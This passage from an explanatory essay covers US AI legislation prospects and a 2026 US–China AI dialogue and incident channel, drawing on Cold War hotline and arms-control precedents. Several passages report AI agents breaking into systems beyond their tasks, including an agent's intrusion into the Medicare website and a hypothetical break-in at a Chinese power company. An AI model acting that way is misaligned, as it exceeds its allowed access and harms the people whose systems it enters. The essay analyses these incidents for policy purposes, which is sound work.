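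Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republicans, and several Republican senators have already called for action on AI. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and, if everyone votes, 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 40 in the House. Wiblin wants much stricter rules than Congress has considered, and does not think enough members would vote for them.

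Narrower measures have better prospects. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally, and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, also covers internal models. Wiblin thinks large majorities might support incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and better security against theft by China. Better security is the easiest to justify to people who want the United States to stay ahead, because it protects that lead as well as the public.

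Committees can also make company executives testify under oath about incidents and unpublished tests, and the president cannot veto this. Such hearings could prepare the way for AI legislation, as the hearings on drug prices did in 1962, when a bill was ready before the thalidomide story broke. Wiblin guesses that Congress will pass strong rules over a veto only after another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in, and advises people to draft those rules now. A frightened Congress may otherwise adopt whatever proposal is already available.

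CAISI's best chance in the meantime may be a spending bill. Trump would have to risk a government shutdown to veto one, and he is unlikely to do that over $100 million, particularly as Kratsios has already said the centre needs more. Congress could also make the money conditional on CAISI publishing its test results again.

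## Can rivals build safety arrangements together?

An American or Chinese law that let officials stop a dangerous model would not apply to companies in the other country, such as Moonshot in China or Anthropic in the United States. Each government therefore has to negotiate for any protection from accidents in the other's AI industry. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and journalists soon compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

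### Three Cold War agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. The hotline carried typed messages, not calls, which gave leaders time to think and made translation mistakes less likely. Both sides used Norwegian encryption machines that anyone could buy, so neither had to reveal its own codes. Operators sent a test message every hour, so they would have noticed a fault quickly.

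The hotline proved useful in the Middle East war of June 1967, when the leaders exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and US carriers launched aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Kosygin could check Johnson's claim. The link still exists and now carries email.

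The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries can detect debris or signals from these explosions without entering the tester's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so verifying a ban on them would have required inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered at most three, so the treaty allows underground tests as long as no debris crosses a border.

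The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is still in force and greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race. Kennedy won over his generals and the Senate partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before. France and China did not sign, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

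The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 followed years of harassment between the American and Soviet navies. In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations, to use agreed signals and not to aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks. It didn't limit how many ships either navy could have or where they could sail. Captains could see and photograph violations, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. This agreement also remains in force.

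All three agreements were narrow, did little to limit either side's weapons programme and dealt with a danger that both governments had experienced. Each side could also use its own ships, aircraft or operators to check compliance. But these are only the agreements that lasted. From 1958 the nuclear powers also observed an informal pause in all testing, which would have limited their programmes far more, and it collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961.

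### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Americans wanted to talk about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese wanted to criticise American restrictions on their industry. Some Americans complained privately that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not seriously discuss the risks of frontier models. The two sides did not meet again for more than two years.

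In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise because neither country was known to be planning to give up that control. Neither can check whether the other is keeping the promise, because nobody outside a command system can see what software advises the people in it.

Trump's administration showed little interest in an AI safety dialogue with China until Anthropic announced Mythos. On 24 April 2026, less than three weeks later, a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing. Geopolitechs suggests a possible reason for the change. If the United States delays its strongest models for review, it has a reason to want China to do the same, and restricting access to a dangerous model achieves little if criminals can get an equivalent one from the other country.

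At the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a "protocol", partly to keep such models away from non-state actors. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the two governments had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The agreement was probably a reaction to Mythos, though the presidents also had trade to discuss and would have met anyway.

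The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel after Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical on these two points. The governments' other statements differ more.

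| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording", but its own text has "AI" |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Military AI | Humans should always be involved in military decisions | AI should stay under human control, with no specific military limits |
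| Rules for the whole world | Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" | The United Nations should be the main channel |

The dispute over the name matters little, except that it shows how loosely "agreed" can be used. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his term, and that China neither confirmed nor denied it. The difference over the United Nations is more serious. Some Chinese analysts worry that an exclusive arrangement with Washington would make it harder for China to speak for developing countries. China's foreign ministry now presents the bilateral dialogue as an addition to the UN's work, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

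### Trump and the American lead

Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. At the White House, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes Trump as reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

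Trump said much the same in Shenzhen in November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. He said the United States was proud to lead the world in superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good", but added that "we have to be careful".

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to allow talks. Some Chinese observers see the opposite pattern, in which Washington seeks negotiated limits when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Trump's behaviour partly fits both views, since he has agreed to talk while refusing limits and tightening chip controls. A leader who feels far ahead risks little by talking, but he also has little reason to make concessions. If the lead shrinks, the security dilemma will make Trump more afraid that a limit would help China.

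### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. The understanding did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but also vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or whether someone would have to confirm every strike. On the day of the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies.

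It is unclear whether the promised dialogue took place. On 24 November Caixin still described it as due that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November. By early December neither government seems to have announced that the officials had met. The officials may have met quietly, or the governments may regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised dialogue. But the two governments had announced each earlier step within days, so their silence suggests that the meeting was delayed or produced little.

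The incident channel had made no more visible progress. Neither government had publicly named the officials who would answer messages, defined what counts as an incident, or reported testing the channel.

Military talks moved somewhat faster. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai two weeks later to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents was slow because American officials disagreed among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

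### Who would call whom?

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network while doing a harmless research task, and Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in the United States. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who points out that it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

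Washington might not know the answer itself. In 1967 Johnson commanded the aircraft he was explaining, but here officials would first have to find out which company was responsible and then ask it. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice that its agent had broken into the Medicare website. If that website had been Chinese, the hotline could have gone unused all summer because nobody in Washington knew there was anything to report.

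The choice of officials is also awkward. Bessent and He Lifeng run the dialogue, but finance ministries and trade negotiators don't investigate computer intrusions. The NSA and China's Ministry of State Security have much more relevant expertise, but each spies on the other country.

To show that the break-in was an accident, an AI company could hand over its records of what it told the agent to do and what the agent did. Chinese officials could not easily tell whether the records were complete, and a spy agency that wanted to disguise an attack as an accident would prepare convincing ones. The company might also refuse to share its records because they could reveal how it trains its models. Stopping the agent would at least let the power company see the intrusion end, though it would not prove that the break-in was an accident.

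When an attacker uses an open-weight model, there may be no company that can identify them. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks in 2026 used a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek may have known no more than the banks about who was running it. If South Korea had called Beijing, officials there would probably have said truthfully that they didn't know who the attacker was and been unable to help.

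Some of these problems have practical solutions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what negotiators still have to settle:

- which events count as serious
- how soon a government must report them
- what information it must share
- what happens if it fails to report

According to the account, people close to the Chinese negotiators said there had been too little time for such details in September. Both governments would also need their own companies to report incidents quickly. In 2026, neither country's national law required this everywhere, though officials in both were working on reporting rules.

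The Incidents at Sea Agreement may be a better model for AI than the hotline, because leaders use a hotline in rare crises, while AI agents have already caused a series of small break-ins. A similar agreement could require companies to make their agents identifiable and tell those agents to stay out of hospitals and power grids. It could also bring technical staff together every year to examine what went wrong. Victims could detect many of the violations in their own systems. But enforcement may be harder than at sea, where a navy can discipline a captain, because the American government has so far relied mostly on AI companies' promises.

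Any channel also needs someone willing to answer. When an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, US officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. The two countries opened a defence hotline in 2008, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined his American counterpart's call. Chinese leaders have repeatedly suspended military contacts to show displeasure, so these contacts are likely to be cut when tensions are high and a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

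### Do such channels lead to limits?

Supporters of the dialogue can argue that officials need to agree on small things before they attempt large ones. Officials can hardly negotiate a rule to prevent serious incidents if they don't agree on what a serious incident is. Regular meetings also create a group of people on each side who know the subject and one another. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said after the Washington summit that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stable relations more durable, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

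The Cold War offers some support for this view. The Soviet Union and several Western navies copied the Incidents at Sea Agreement in the 1980s, and in 1989 the American and Soviet militaries adopted similar rules for encounters on land and in the air. The hotline is weaker evidence. Diplomats signed the test ban less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, but they had been negotiating a ban since 1958, and the missile crisis had given both leaders a reason to conclude one.

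Critics can argue that a modest agreement takes the place of a stronger one. Fallout from nuclear tests had made families worry about radioactive milk, but much of the public pressure disappeared once the tests moved underground. A treaty banning all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has never come into force. An AI dialogue could likewise let officials claim to be dealing with the danger while leaving AI, in Trump's words, exactly where it is.

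That objection would be stronger if an international limit were close. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, so the incident channel is probably not taking the place of one. The channel is more likely to weaken the case for domestic rules, if the administration tells Congress that talks with China make them unnecessary, though there is no sign yet that it has. The channel requires almost nothing, so it is worth having even if it never leads to a treaty, provided that nobody counts it as a limit on AI.

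A similar attempt to limit hacking had mixed results. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks to help its own companies, and they created a regular dialogue with a hotline. The security company FireEye saw fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had started the year before the agreement. The dialogue lapsed under Trump, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The two governments had defined the forbidden act fairly clearly but had not agreed on how to establish who had committed it.

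Verification is the main obstacle to further cooperation on AI. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has said he expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be a modest step in that direction. But Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint tests could be used to collect intelligence on Chinese companies, and would probably reject any inspection of a model's weights, code or training data. They also doubt that an American promise would survive a change of president, which is reasonable given that Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

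A promise about released models would be the easiest to check. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and see whether its safeguards hold, and Chinese experts can test public American models, at least from abroad. Models that a company uses only internally are harder to check, as underground nuclear tests were, because outsiders can't observe them without access that neither side wants to grant. The two governments might therefore find it easiest to agree on released models, although that agreement would not have covered the agent that broke into the Medicare website.
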